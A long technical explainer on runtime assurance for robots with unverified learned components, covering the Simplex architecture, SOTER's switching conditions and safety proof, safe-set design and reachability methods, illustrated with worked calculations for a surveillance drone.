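# Designing safe robot software around unverified learned components in an unknown environment

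## The drone, its unverified parts and the role of runtime assurance

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a way to build safe machines that use software nobody has proved safe. A capable but unverified program controls the machine, while a monitor checks the machine as it runs and switches to a simpler, verified controller before the machine can break a safety requirement. The idea comes from control engineering in the 1990s. Robotics now needs it more because robots depend on machine learning and third-party software, which usually come without a proof of safety.

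A drone patrols a city on its own. It must never hit an obstacle, and it must land before its battery runs out. Its builders have not verified the software that recognises its surroundings and plans its route, and they cannot list everything it may meet in the air. The best-known worked example of this design problem is *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework from the University of California, Berkeley and the research institute SRI International. It makes runtime assurance part of the language in which programmers write the robot's software, so they can give each unverified component its own protection.

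### The software stack

The top layer of the drone's software is the application, in this case a surveillance protocol that chooses the next place to visit so that the drone keeps returning to every surveillance point. The route planner computes a list of waypoints leading to that target, and the line through them is the reference trajectory. Motion control takes the waypoints one at a time and computes the low-level commands that steer the drone along the line. The drone never follows the line exactly, because it has inertia and noisy sensors, and at speed it swings wide of the corners.

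These layers get their information from state estimation and perception. State estimation turns sensor readings into estimates of the drone's position and velocity. Perception detects obstacles and passes them to the planner and to motion control. Desai, Qadeer and Seshia's *Programming Safe Robotics Systems* describes the same surveillance drone with a perception module and a flight controller that tracks the operating mode and prioritizes critical events. SOTER's version of the stack has neither. The lack of a perception module matters because it reflects an assumption that the drone starts with a complete map of its obstacles and so has none to detect.

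Much of this software is hard to prove correct, and the reasons differ from layer to layer. To plan a route in flight, the drone must solve an optimisation problem or run a fast search, and programmers often take the solver or search routine from a third-party library such as the Open Motion Planning Library. The motion controller may be a neural network trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), a controller tuned for one task without considering safety, or whatever the drone's manufacturer ships. Perception usually relies on a neural network too, but nobody has a mathematical definition of what that network should recognise, so there is no specification to prove it against.

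Desai and colleagues tested two such motion controllers with nothing to protect the drone. One came with PX4, an open-source autopilot, and had to fly repeatedly through four waypoints. It optimises for time, and during fast manoeuvres it had less control over the drone, which overshot and flew trajectories that collided with obstacles. The other, built from data, had to follow a figure of eight, and on some runs the drone strayed dangerously far from the loop. Both controllers flew well most of the time, so discarding them would sacrifice a good deal of performance to avoid a few dangerous moments.

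Even when a learned component behaves well, it is too complex to verify or test exhaustively in practice, so the designer cannot be sure that it always will. Newer models have not made this easier. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still find severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply formal verification directly to large learned models. They recommend that engineers build explicit boundaries around the model instead of trying to make it the trusted core of the machine.

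### Two requirements and a missing model

The drone must never collide with an obstacle or crash because of a low battery. When the charge runs low, landing takes priority over the mission. Desai and colleagues divide obstacle avoidance between two layers of the software stack. The route planner must produce only reference trajectories that are clear of obstacles, and motion control must keep the drone close enough to the trajectory, since it could otherwise overshoot a clear route and hit something.

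These properties only state that certain bad things never happen. None of them requires the drone to do its job, so a drone that stays on the ground satisfies them all. The safety guarantee therefore does not cover the patrol itself, and a designer who cares about the patrol has to keep the fast, unverified software in control for as much of the flight as safety allows.

The requirements also don't mention neural networks. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) recommends writing requirements this way. A requirement such as a minimum distance from every object is easy to state for the whole vehicle, but it may be impossible to write an exact specification of the component that tells people from other objects. The paper argues that designers can do without one.

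The same paper describes formal verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property the system should have, Φ. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it does not, the verifier typically returns a counterexample, an execution in which the system violates the property. Engineers can supply all three inputs for a device driver. For the drone, they have Φ, which consists of the two requirements. They have only part of S, because they can describe the airframe and their own code but hardly a trained network or a library whose inner workings they do not know. They have no adequate E.

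A system can sometimes be verified even when its environment is unknown. Engineers commonly over-approximate the environment by letting the model do anything within certain constraints, including things the real environment could never do. If the system satisfies the property in this model, it will also satisfy it in reality. But Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for a vehicle in rush-hour traffic, because designers may be unable even to list the variables that matter, and an over-approximate model would produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful. The drone has the same problem. If the model allows an object to appear anywhere, at any speed, one can appear a metre ahead of a drone flying at 8 m/s. No controller can avoid it, so the verifier rejects every design, good or bad.

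### Correct by construction, and where it stops

A system is correct by construction when the way engineers build it guarantees the required property, so they don't have to check the finished product. One of the two classical forms that Seshia and colleagues give interleaves verification with the steps of the design. Chip designers, for example, describe how data moves between registers, use tools to translate that description step by step into a circuit, and verify along the way.

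The other form builds the verification into the tool. In reactive synthesis, the designer writes a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually happen, and an algorithm computes a controller that satisfies it. Robotics tools such as TuLiP and LTLMoP model the physical world as a finite set of states and transitions, then search for a strategy that meets the specification within that model. The resulting finite automaton serves as the robot's high-level controller.

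Desai, Qadeer and Seshia object that such a strategy is safe only in the abstract model, and the real drone can deviate from that model. Someone must also implement the automaton in software that interacts with the low-level controllers, and the proof does not cover that step. The computation scales poorly as the mission grows more complex and the workspace larger.

Seshia and colleagues were even more doubtful about systems with learned parts. The October 2017 revision of their July 2016 paper gives two reasons for adding protection at run time. The first is that verification is undecidable in most instances, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. This is true even of checking whether a linear hybrid system, which combines simple continuous motion with jumps between modes, can reach a given state. The second reason is that the environment is difficult to model. They concluded that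 it would be difficult, if not impossible, to synthesise correct-by-construction systems in many settings, including autonomous driving, and that designers should combine verification at design time with verification and recovery at run time.

The missing environment model is a harder problem than undecidability. Engineers can often get around undecidability by restricting themselves to a tractable class of problems or accepting a method that sometimes returns no answer, but a better algorithm cannot supply a missing environment model. When the three researchers returned to the subject in 2022, they based their case for run-time protection on the environment. They argued that many AI systems operate in surroundings that nobody can specify beforehand, so there will always be some for which no proof exists. They also made runtime assurance one of fifteen principles. The earlier text had five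 principles and mentioned run-time verification only as part of an integrated design method. By 2022 they could cite frameworks that had successfully wrapped unverified components, but they noted that these frameworks covered only specific classes of systems or required engineers to design the monitors and recovery strategies by hand.

Runtime assurance still needs an environment model, because a proof that the verified controller keeps the drone safe is a proof about some system S in some environment E. But S shrinks from the entire software stack to the simple controller and the logic that switches to it, and E shrinks to the environment assumptions on which their safety depends, such as a maximum wind speed. Seshia and colleagues want designers to choose assumptions that the system can monitor while it operates.

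### From Simplex to SOTER

The 2017 paper gives the Simplex architecture as an example of this kind of protection. Simplex dates from at least 1998, when Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan published a conference paper on safely upgrading control systems while they run. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites that paper. Lui Sha made the general case in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

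Sha has illustrated the principle with a system that checks the output of a new, unverified sorting program before using it and keeps a slow but verified bubble sort in reserve. The system sorts correctly whatever the new program does, even if the "program" is a person sorting by hand, and the verified routine guarantees a minimum level of performance. A computer can discard a badly sorted list and start again, but a drone can't undo its movement towards a wall. The check in flight therefore has to cover what could happen next, and the switch to the backup has to happen while there is still room to brake.

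Simplex assigns three roles:

- The advanced controller is the high-performance component, often learned or third-party, about which nobody has proved anything.
- The safe controller is the simpler, verified component that takes over, usually at some cost in speed or efficiency.
- The decision module, also verified, periodically decides which of the two controllers is in command. The time between two of its runs is the decision period, Δ.

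These three and the safety requirement they enforce make up an RTA module. A switch from the advanced controller to the safe controller is called a takeover, or a disengagement in SOTER.

A spare copy of the advanced controller could not serve as the safe controller, because two copies of one network will misread the same scene in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. Simplex instead relies on a different and much simpler algorithm. Engineers have long trusted this pattern with aircraft, and Desai and colleagues mention its use in avionics, citing a controller for the automatic landing of an F-16. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, also mentions its use in spacecraft autonomy.

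SOTER's version of Simplex grew out of work on programming languages. It builds on P, a language for event-driven software that Microsoft had used for the USB 3.0 drivers in Windows 8.1. *DRONA* (Desai, Saha and colleagues, 2017) dealt with teams of mobile robots. According to the project's website, the researchers built and verified a mail-delivery system and within minutes found bugs that hours of random simulation had missed. Such verification relies on simplified models of the low-level controllers and the physical world, and the real ones may behave differently. Later the same year, *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics* (Desai, Dreossi and Seshia, 2017) added run-time monitoring to model checking, which systematically explores a program's possible executions.

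SOTER followed in 2018 and aimed to fix what it describes as gaps in earlier uses of Simplex. Engineers had either protected a single component or wrapped a large system in one instance of Simplex, and a safe controller and decision module for a whole large system can be infeasible to design and verify. SOTER lets them build the protection from several smaller RTA modules. Its compiler generates each decision module from a short declaration, whereas earlier work had mostly left programmers without language support for timing and communication. Earlier techniques also had no principled, safe way to return command to the advanced controller after a takeover, so one dangerous moment could leave a robot slow for the rest of its mission. SOTER's switching rule covers the return as well, under conditions that the paper proves sufficient for safety.

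Their case study is much easier than flying in a real city. They assumed that every obstacle is static and known in advance, that there is no wind, and that the state estimators are trustworthy and accurate within known bounds. They left unknown environments, such as those with moving obstacles, to future work. Their results therefore cover dangers from the drone's own planner or motion control in a fully mapped world. A drone whose map may be wrong, or whose perception may fail, needs further protection.

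The example below uses the same kind of surveillance drone, with illustrative values that do not come from SOTER. Its decision period is much longer for the battery than for obstacles, because the battery's charge changes far more slowly than the drone's position.

| Example drone | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 8 m/s |
| Braking, and worst-case acceleration | 4 m/s² |
| Position error | 0.3 m |
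| Decision period Δ for obstacles | 0.1 s |
| Decision period Δ for the battery | 5 s |
| Battery capacity | 80 Wh |
| Battery gauge error | 5 percentage points |
| Power in hover, cruise and descent | 250 W |
| Worst-case power | 400 W |
| Maximum height | 60 m |
| Descent speed | 1.5 m/s |

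## The conditions under which switching controllers keeps the drone safe

The example drone's decision module for obstacles picks a controller ten times a second, so the designer has to turn the requirement into a test that a computer can run on the drone's current state. Desai and colleagues do this with sets of states. They prove that switching keeps the drone safe if the sets, the two controllers and their timing satisfy a short list of conditions.

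### From a requirement to a set of states

A state describes the drone completely at one instant. For obstacle avoidance it must include at least position and velocity, and for the battery at least charge and height. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety constraints. A drone is safe if it never enters an inadmissible state.

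SOTER's states also describe the software, including the latest message on every channel between programs and which controller's output is switched on. This matters during a takeover because the advanced controller's last command stays in effect until the safe controller sends its own.

The decision module also has to look ahead. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), it may be too late to step in only when a learning system is about to break its specification. SOTER uses reachable sets to express where the drone could go next:

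- Reach(s, SC, t) contains every state the drone can enter within time t if it starts in state s and only the safe controller commands it.
- Reach(s, any, t) contains every state the drone can enter within time t if the commands are arbitrary.

Both sets cover the whole interval from now until t. If the drone could hit a lamp post after half a second and be clear of it after one second, the collision is still in the one-second set. Even with a single controller, the set usually contains many states, because the surroundings can affect the drone in many ways.

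The designer then chooses two sets of states. The drone must never leave the first, Safe. The second, Safer, lies inside Safe and contains the states in which the drone may switch back to the advanced controller. R(Safe, t) is the part of Safe from which no commands can take the drone out of Safe within time t.

### The switching rule

An RTA module, as a formal object, has six parts: the advanced controller, the safe controller, the decision module, Δ, Safe and Safer. Every Δ, the decision module reads the current state s and applies this rule, in which ⊆ means "lies entirely inside":

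- If the safe controller is in command and s is in Safer, command returns to the advanced controller.
- If the advanced controller is in command and Reach(s, any, 2Δ) ⊆ Safe is false, the safe controller takes over.
- Otherwise, nothing changes.

Each module starts with the safe controller active, so the advanced controller does not fly the drone until the decision module has determined that the drone is in Safer.

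### The conditions on a module

Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it satisfies five conditions:

- P1a: the decision module runs every Δ, and the time between two runs of either controller is at most Δ.
- P1b: both controllers publish on the same output channels.
- P2a: Reach(Safe, SC, ∞) ⊆ Safe. From any state in Safe, the drone stays in Safe for as long as the safe controller commands it.
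- P2b: from any state in Safe, the safe controller brings the drone into Safer after some finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- P3: Reach(Safer, any, 2Δ) ⊆ Safe. From any state in Safer, no commands can take the drone out of Safe within 2Δ.

P1a limits how long the drone can fly on an old command after a takeover. In SOTER's sample program, the advanced motion controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the safe one every 60, and the decision module every 150, so the safe controller should act within 60 milliseconds of a switch. P1b ensures that the safe controller's commands replace all of the advanced controller's. If the advanced controller could also tilt the rotors through a channel the safe controller lacked, its last tilt command would stay in effect after the takeover.

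P2a is the most demanding condition. It has no time limit, and it has to hold from every state in Safe because the designer can't choose where a takeover will happen.

P2b serves performance, and the safety proof does not use it. Without it, the safe controller could leave the drone hovering in a corner for the rest of the mission. The drone has to stay in Safer for at least Δ because the decision module checks only once per Δ and could otherwise miss a brief visit. For the battery, P2b can hold only if the drone can recharge, since landing adds no charge.

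Desai and colleagues' formula for P2b is stronger than their description of it. It applies to every state in Reach(s, SC, T), where T is the finite time, including the starting state. Read literally, the formula puts every state of Safe in Safer. P3 would then mean that no controller could ever take the drone out of Safe, so the drone would need no protection. The formula makes sense if it refers only to the states at time T. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using separate symbols for the states reachable at exactly a given time and those reachable at any point up to it.

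P3 covers returning control to the advanced controller. It is stronger than requiring Safer to lie inside Safe, because a drone that starts in Safer must also remain in Safe for 2Δ, whatever the advanced controller does.

### Why a well-formed module stays in the safe set

SOTER's safety theorem states that a well-formed module never leaves Safe if it starts there with the safe controller in command. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true. The invariant is that the drone is in Safe whenever the safe controller is in command, and that Reach(s, any, Δ) ⊆ Safe whenever the advanced controller is in command. The second condition means that no commands can take the drone out of Safe within the next Δ.

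The proof looks at a run of the decision module at some time T and considers everything that can happen.

If the safe controller is in command and keeps it, P2a keeps the drone in Safe.

If command returns to the advanced controller, the drone must be in Safer. By P3, it cannot leave Safe before T + 2Δ, whatever the advanced controller does. So at every moment up to T + Δ, when the decision module runs again, the drone cannot leave Safe for at least another Δ.

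A takeover happens only if the drone could leave Safe within 2Δ. But the invariant held just before T, so the drone cannot leave Safe within Δ, even if it is still following the advanced controller's last command. By P1a, the safe controller runs at least once in that time, while the drone is still in Safe, and P2a applies from then on.

If the advanced controller keeps command, the takeover test has just shown that the drone cannot leave Safe within 2Δ, so at the next run there is again at least Δ before the drone could leave Safe.

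The look-ahead is 2Δ because up to Δ can pass before the decision module runs again, and up to another Δ before the safe controller acts. Suppose the example drone used a look-ahead of Δ, which is 0.1 seconds. It could pass one check while just over 0.1 seconds from leaving Safe. By the next check it could be at the boundary, and the decision module would order a takeover. If the safe controller had run just before this check, it might not run again for another 0.1 seconds. In that time the drone would fly about 0.8 metres on the advanced controller's last command and leave Safe. With a look-ahead of 2Δ, the decision module would have ordered the takeover at the earlier check.

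Other designs need to check only one control period ahead. In the design by Damare and colleagues, the decision module checks each command before the system carries it out. The safe controller takes over if the command could make the system unsafe during the next control period, or leave it in a state from which the safe controller could not keep it safe afterward. Since the safe controller replaces the command immediately, there is no second delay to cover, but the decision module has to examine every command.

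*ULGEN* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023), a successor to SOTER with two of the same researchers, removes the second delay in another way. It runs the decision and then the chosen controller in a single uninterrupted step, so its version of P3 covers only one decision period. Yalcinkaya and colleagues criticise SOTER for not defining which program runs first when the decision module and the controllers are due at the same moment. In SOTER's proof, 2Δ allows for an unlucky order, because a safe controller that runs just before the takeover runs again within Δ, but it does not allow for a safe controller that runs late.

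### What the proof assumes about the advanced controller

None of these steps depends on how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so it makes no difference whether the controller is a well-trained neural network, a badly trained one or a program that an attacker has altered. Apart from P1a and P1b, which concern the controller's timing and output channels, the designer needs to know only the set of outputs it can produce, because this set defines "any" in Reach(s, any, 2Δ). If the strongest command produces an acceleration of 4 m/s², the calculation already includes a drone that accelerates at 4 m/s² towards the nearest wall.

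Yalcinkaya and colleagues tried this with a deliberately useless advanced controller that ignored its inputs and commanded a two-wheeled robot to turn left 20% of the time and drive forward 80% of the time. A search tool varied the starting positions of the robot and its charging station over 100 simulations, looking for a case in which the battery ran out. It found none, and the robot completed its patrol every time.

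This independence makes the module more cautious than it needs to be with a good advanced controller. The safe controller takes over whenever some command could be dangerous, even if the advanced controller would never give it. Desai and colleagues note that a designer could get a more precise answer by computing only what the two actual controllers can do, but that would require analysing the advanced controller. The test that Damare and colleagues use is a good compromise because it checks the command the advanced controller has actually proposed, without needing a model of how that controller works.

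The theorem depends on the assumed set of outputs including every command the advanced controller can send. If the controller can send a stronger command than the designer allowed for, the drone can leave Safe sooner than the decision module calculates. A simple, verified limiter on the command channel would prevent this.

### What the compiler can check

In SOTER, the programmer declares an RTA module by specifying the advanced controller, the safe controller, Δ, and two functions. One function tests whether a state is in Safer, and the other tests whether the drone could leave Safe within 2Δ. The compiler generates the decision module from this declaration. According to Desai and colleagues, it also checks that the RTA module is well-formed.

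The compiler can check P1a and P1b this way because it only has to compare three periods and two lists of channels. It can't establish P2a, P2b or P3 from the declaration, which contains neither the equations of the drone's motion nor the safe set. The programmer supplies the two test functions, and the declaration wouldn't reveal a takeover test that always returns "no danger".

The designer has to prove these three conditions with other tools. Desai and colleagues assume that this is possible, but their paper does not cover the process. For their own drone they used FaSTrack, which generates a controller that follows a planned path within a known error, and the Level Set Toolbox, which computes reachable sets numerically. Yalcinkaya and colleagues state more explicitly that the programmer is responsible for the corresponding conditions in ULGEN, because neither the compiler nor the software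 that runs the program enforces them.

The switching logic is correct by construction, but the safety of the complete module also depends on the designer's proofs. Those proofs rest on assumptions about the environment, so the designer has to account for the assumed maximum wind speed, for example, when computing every reachable set.

### Two safe sets that fail

Read literally, the Safe sets that Desai and colleagues describe do not satisfy P2a. Each is the set of states in which the requirement holds now. For obstacles, this is the region that no obstacle occupies. For the battery, it is every state with a charge above zero.

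Suppose the example drone is 1 metre from a wall and flying towards it at 8 m/s. It is not touching anything, so it is in the first of these sets. It can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 metres to stop, and it will hit the wall at about 7.5 m/s. No safe controller can prevent this. The switching rule does not help either, because the decision module would let the drone get within about 1.7 metres of the wall, the farthest it can travel in 2Δ, or 0.2 seconds, before ordering a takeover.

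Now suppose the drone is at its maximum height of 60 metres with 1% of its charge, or 0.8 Wh. Its charge is above zero, but landing takes 40 seconds at 1.5 m/s. At 250 W the battery lasts less than 12 seconds, so the drone loses power while still more than 40 metres up.

The theorem does not apply to these examples, because a module with such a safe set is not well-formed. SOTER's actual battery test is better than the stated set because it reserves enough charge to land from the maximum height. For obstacles, Desai and colleagues rely on FaSTrack to generate a controller that meets the conditions, but they describe the safe set only by the drone's position, not its speed.

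The repair is to keep only the states from which the safe controller can go on meeting the requirement:

Safe = all states s for which Reach(s, SC, ∞) ⊆ Admissible

For obstacles, Damare and colleagues call a combination of position and velocity recoverable if a drone that starts there never touches anything under the safe controller. For the battery, a combination of height and charge is recoverable if the drone lands from it with some charge left.

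This set satisfies P2a by definition. Suppose the safe controller takes the drone from a state s in the set to another state, s′. Any state the drone can reach from s′ under the safe controller can also be reached from s and is therefore admissible, so s′ is in the set too. This is also the largest set of admissible states that satisfies P2a. The drone never leaves such a set under the safe controller, so every state in it is recoverable. A better safe controller makes the set of recoverable states larger, which lets the advanced controller fly in more of the workspace.

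Computing the whole set of recoverable states is often impossible. According to Könighofer and colleagues, no algorithm can find the least restrictive protection for every system that combines continuous motion with jumps between modes. Designers therefore use a subset, but they can't choose just any subset, because the safe controller might carry the drone out of it.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, faced this problem with a delivery robot on a pavement 2 metres wide. They selected the states within 1 metre of the path from which the safe controller would return the robot to it. A robot just inside that limit and heading outwards can still cross it before coming back, so they also required the safe controller to keep the robot within the selected states.

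Damare and colleagues find a suitable set without computing reachable sets at all. They use a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall below zero while the safe controller is in command. The states with h above zero can then serve as Safe. For a drone at distance d from a wall, flying straight at it with speed v and able to brake at a, one such function is

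h = d − v²/(2a)

Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant until the drone stops. In the example, the drone is 1 metre from the wall and moving at 8 m/s, so h is 1 − 8 = −7, which means the drone is already 7 metres too close to stop in time.

### Choosing Δ and the safer set

A longer decision period makes the drone more cautious. Because the decision module checks less often, the safe controller, which is slower, has to take over further from obstacles and is used in more of the workspace. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) shows a related effect in a version of SOTER for a widely used robotics platform. In that paper, Δ is the number of upcoming waypoints that the decision module checks. Raising Δ from one to two made a simulated drone in a walled area stay further from the walls.

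A shorter period restricts the advanced controller less, but P1a then requires both controllers to run at least that often, and the decision module has less time for its calculation.

Desai and colleagues leave the programmer to choose Δ and Safer. Yalcinkaya and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest period and a small region for the advanced controller, then increasing both step by step. This is a sensible way to improve performance, but the designer has to prove P3 again for each new choice, because a successful test flight does not prove it.

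Safer also determines how often the drone switches back and forth. Under the switching rule, what happens in a given state can depend on which controller is already in command:

| State of the drone | If the advanced controller is in command | If the safe controller is in command |
|---|---|---|
| In Safer | It keeps command | Command returns to the advanced controller |
| In R(Safe, 2Δ) but not in Safer | It keeps command | It keeps command |
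| In R(Safe, Δ) but not in R(Safe, 2Δ) | The safe controller takes over | It keeps command |
| In Safe but not in R(Safe, Δ) | Cannot happen in a well-formed module | It keeps command |

In the band between Safer and the edge of R(Safe, 2Δ), whichever controller is in command keeps it, much as a thermostat leaves the heating on or off between its two switching temperatures. Desai and colleagues warn that if this band is too narrow, the drone may switch controllers more often. In their obstacle experiments, however, they set Safer equal to R(Safe, 2Δ), the largest set that P3 allows. The band then has no width, so the advanced controller regains command at the same boundary where it loses it.

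They also argue that P3 prevents an immediate switch back, because the advanced controller stays in command for at least Δ. Any switching rule would ensure this, since the decision module does not run again until Δ has passed. After that time, P3 guarantees only that the drone is in R(Safe, Δ), but the drone must be in R(Safe, 2Δ) to keep the safe controller from taking over. If the advanced controller keeps steering towards a wall and the safe controller keeps steering away, the example drone could change controllers ten times a second.

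Rapid switching seems to have been rare. Desai and colleagues counted 109 takeovers in 104 hours of simulated flight, or about one an hour. Rapid switching cannot break the safety guarantee, because the proof covers every switch. But it can make the flight slow and jerky, and Jäger and colleagues warn that switching too quickly between two stable controllers can make the whole system unstable. This instability could ruin the patrol, but in a well-formed module it could not take the drone out of Safe.

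A designer can prevent rapid switching within SOTER's rule by choosing a smaller Safer. If Safer is R(Safe, 3Δ), then one Δ after control returns to the advanced controller, the drone still has at least 2Δ to spare, so it passes the next check. The advanced controller therefore stays in control for at least 2Δ, and each further Δ of margin guarantees it another Δ. P3 still holds, but P2b becomes harder to satisfy because the safe controller has to take the drone further from danger, which may be impossible in a narrow street.

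Damare and colleagues return command from the safe controller when h is large enough that, at its current rate of change, it would probably stay above zero for a chosen number of control periods. They could guarantee this by assuming the fastest possible rate instead, but the safe controller might then stay in command longer than they would like. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses a hysteresis ratio, which shrinks the region that a vehicle has to re-enter before its advanced controller regains command.

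Designers can also set a minimum time for the safe controller to stay in command. Jäger and colleagues choose this dwell time so that the robot has settled before the advanced controller takes over again. ULGEN can produce a similar effect because each controller has its own decision period. In one of its sample programs, the safe controller keeps command for 50 runs of 16 milliseconds, or 0.8 seconds, before the next decision, while the advanced controller gets only 10 runs, or 0.16 seconds. A minimum time limits how often the controllers can alternate, but if the drone is still near the boundary when that time ends, the advanced controller may lose command again at the next check.

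## Avoiding obstacles with a verified safe controller

To build the RTA module for motion control, Desai and colleagues first design the safe controller, because when it has to take over depends on what it can do. They then work out the takeover condition, and finally choose Δ and the states in which the advanced controller gets command back.

### The takeover distance in one dimension

Suppose the example drone flies straight at a wall. Its safe controller brakes at 4 m/s² until the drone stops, then hovers. At distance d from the wall and speed v, the drone can stop in time if d is at least v²/8, so Safe contains the states in which h = d − v²/8 is not negative.

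The decision module has to order a takeover if any command could take the drone out of Safe within 2Δ, or 0.2 seconds. The worst command is full acceleration towards the wall. At 8 m/s, the calculation goes as follows:

- In 0.2 seconds the drone covers 8 × 0.2 + ½ × 4 × 0.2² = 1.68 metres.
- By then it is flying at 8.8 m/s.
- From that speed it needs 8.8²/(2 × 4) = 9.68 metres to brake.
- The wall may be 0.3 metres closer than the position estimate suggests.

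The sum is 11.66 metres, and the safe controller should take over when the measured distance falls to that figure. If the safe controller could act at the last possible instant, 8.3 metres would be enough. The other 3.36 metres are needed because the system checks only ten times a second and has to allow for the worst the advanced controller could do.

A slow decision module requires a much earlier takeover. With Δ = 0.5 seconds, the drone could travel 10 metres and reach 12 m/s before the safe controller acts. It would then need 18 metres to brake, so the safe controller must take over 28.3 metres from an obstacle. In a square 50 metres across, the drone could approach the far side at full speed for less than half the distance.

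Much of that distance comes from letting the advanced controller accelerate beyond 8 m/s. If a verified limiter caps the drone's speed at 8 m/s, the takeover distance falls to 9.9 metres for the shorter period and 16.3 metres for the longer one.

Returning control to the advanced controller uses the same calculation with a longer look-ahead. Suppose the designer sets Safer to R(Safe, 3Δ) to prevent rapid switching, and the safe controller starts braking 11.66 metres from the wall. After about 0.8 seconds, the drone has slowed to 5 m/s, about 6.8 metres from the wall, and is in Safer again. From there, even 0.3 seconds of the worst command would move it only 1.68 metres closer and bring it to 6.2 m/s, and it could still stop in time. The advanced controller can therefore take over again and turn the drone along the wall.

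This model overestimates how quickly the drone can stop, because a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to tilt backwards before it can brake. At 8.8 m/s, every tenth of a second spent tilting can add almost 0.9 metres to the stopping distance. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) accounts for the drone's limited turning rate when calculating the safe set. Its tests were simulations with a control delay of 0.1 seconds and gusts that could accelerate the drone at up to 1.5 m/s².

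### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

No short formula covers a drone that moves in three dimensions, tilts and drifts in the wind, but *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains a numerical method that does. The method starts from the states the drone must avoid and works backwards in time to find every state from which the drone could end up in one of them.

The method treats the problem as a game between two players. The first chooses the drone's commands to keep it clear of obstacles, while the second chooses the disturbance, such as the wind, to push the drone into them. The second player may respond instantly to the first player's choice, so a state that is safe in the game is safe under the worst disturbance the designer has allowed for.

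The designer first defines a function of the state that is positive outside the obstacles and zero or negative inside them, such as the distance to the nearest surface. The value V(x) of a state x is the lowest figure this function will reach if both players play perfectly from there. A computer finds V by solving a partial differential equation on a grid of states, stepping backwards in time. The states with V above zero form the safe set. The slope of V also gives the safe controller's command u:

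u = the command that maximises min over w of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, w)

Here w is the disturbance and f is the rate at which the state changes. The safe controller picks the command that raises V fastest, or lowers it most slowly, under the worst-case disturbance.

One computation therefore yields both a safe set and a controller that keeps the drone in it, as P2a requires. P2a has no time limit, so the computer has to continue until V stops changing. For the takeover test, the designer has both players, including the one that chooses the commands, push the drone out of Safe, and computes only 2Δ ahead.

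For the drone and the wall, the method would reproduce the boundary d = v²/8. If gusts could accelerate the drone towards the wall at 1 m/s², net braking would fall to 3 m/s², and the stopping distance from 8 m/s would grow from 8 to 10.7 metres.

The computation this method requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the one-dimensional drone needs 10,000 points, and a model with ten variables needs 10²⁰. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split a system into smaller ones, but these work only if the system has a suitable structure.

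Designers can also avoid the grid. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes safe sets defined by the trajectories under the safe controller, so nobody has to write them down in advance. The onboard computer predicts where the proposed command would lead and simulates the safe controller from there. This takes little computation, but one simulated trajectory accounts for only one possible wind.

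*Runtime-Assurance for AI* (De Niz, 2020) uses a Lyapunov function, which works like a bowl with the next waypoint at the bottom. The designer proves that the drone is still in the bowl after the worst misbehaviour between two checks, and that it stays there during the recovery. The bowl moves as the waypoint changes.

### FaSTrack's tracking-error bound

A grid computation can take too long to repeat in flight, and the planned route changes whenever the drone gets a new target. FaSTrack, the tool Desai and colleagues used for their safe controller, moves the expensive part to before the flight. It computes how far the drone can stray from a planned path, whatever that path turns out to be. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, introduced the method with these steps:

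1. The designer writes two models. The planning model is a point that moves at limited speed, simple enough for a fast route planner. The tracking model describes the real drone, including its inertia and the wind.
2. Subtracting one from the other gives the relative state, which describes the drone as seen from the moving point. The map drops out, so the result holds for any arrangement of obstacles.
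3. The two models play a pursuit game. The drone tries to stay close to the point, while the point and the wind try to get it as far away as possible.
4. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives, for each relative state, the greatest distance that will ever occur. The smallest of these values is the tracking-error bound.
5. The computer stores these values and their slopes in lookup tables. The slopes define the safety controller.

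In flight, the software widens every obstacle by the bound before passing it to the planner. Any controller may fly the drone while it is well inside the bound, but the safety controller must take over at the edge. In practice, the planned path is not chosen to evade the drone, so the drone usually stays closer to it than the bound.

Herbert and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. They could handle a model of that size only by splitting it into three parts, one for each direction. The planned point moved at up to 0.5 m/s in each direction, with wind of up to 0.1 m/s. The bound was 0.81 metres in each direction, and the simulated drone always stayed within it. Looking up the safety command took about 5 milliseconds.

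With obstacles widened by 0.81 metres on both sides, the planner would reject any gap narrower than 1.62 metres. The planned point was also slow. The example drone flies sixteen times as fast, and a point moving at that speed would be harder to follow, so it would need a newly computed bound. If the drone cannot keep up with the point, no fixed bound exists. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to this case with a bound that grows by a known amount over time. The extended method still assumes perfect sensing and a tracking model that represents the vehicle perfectly.

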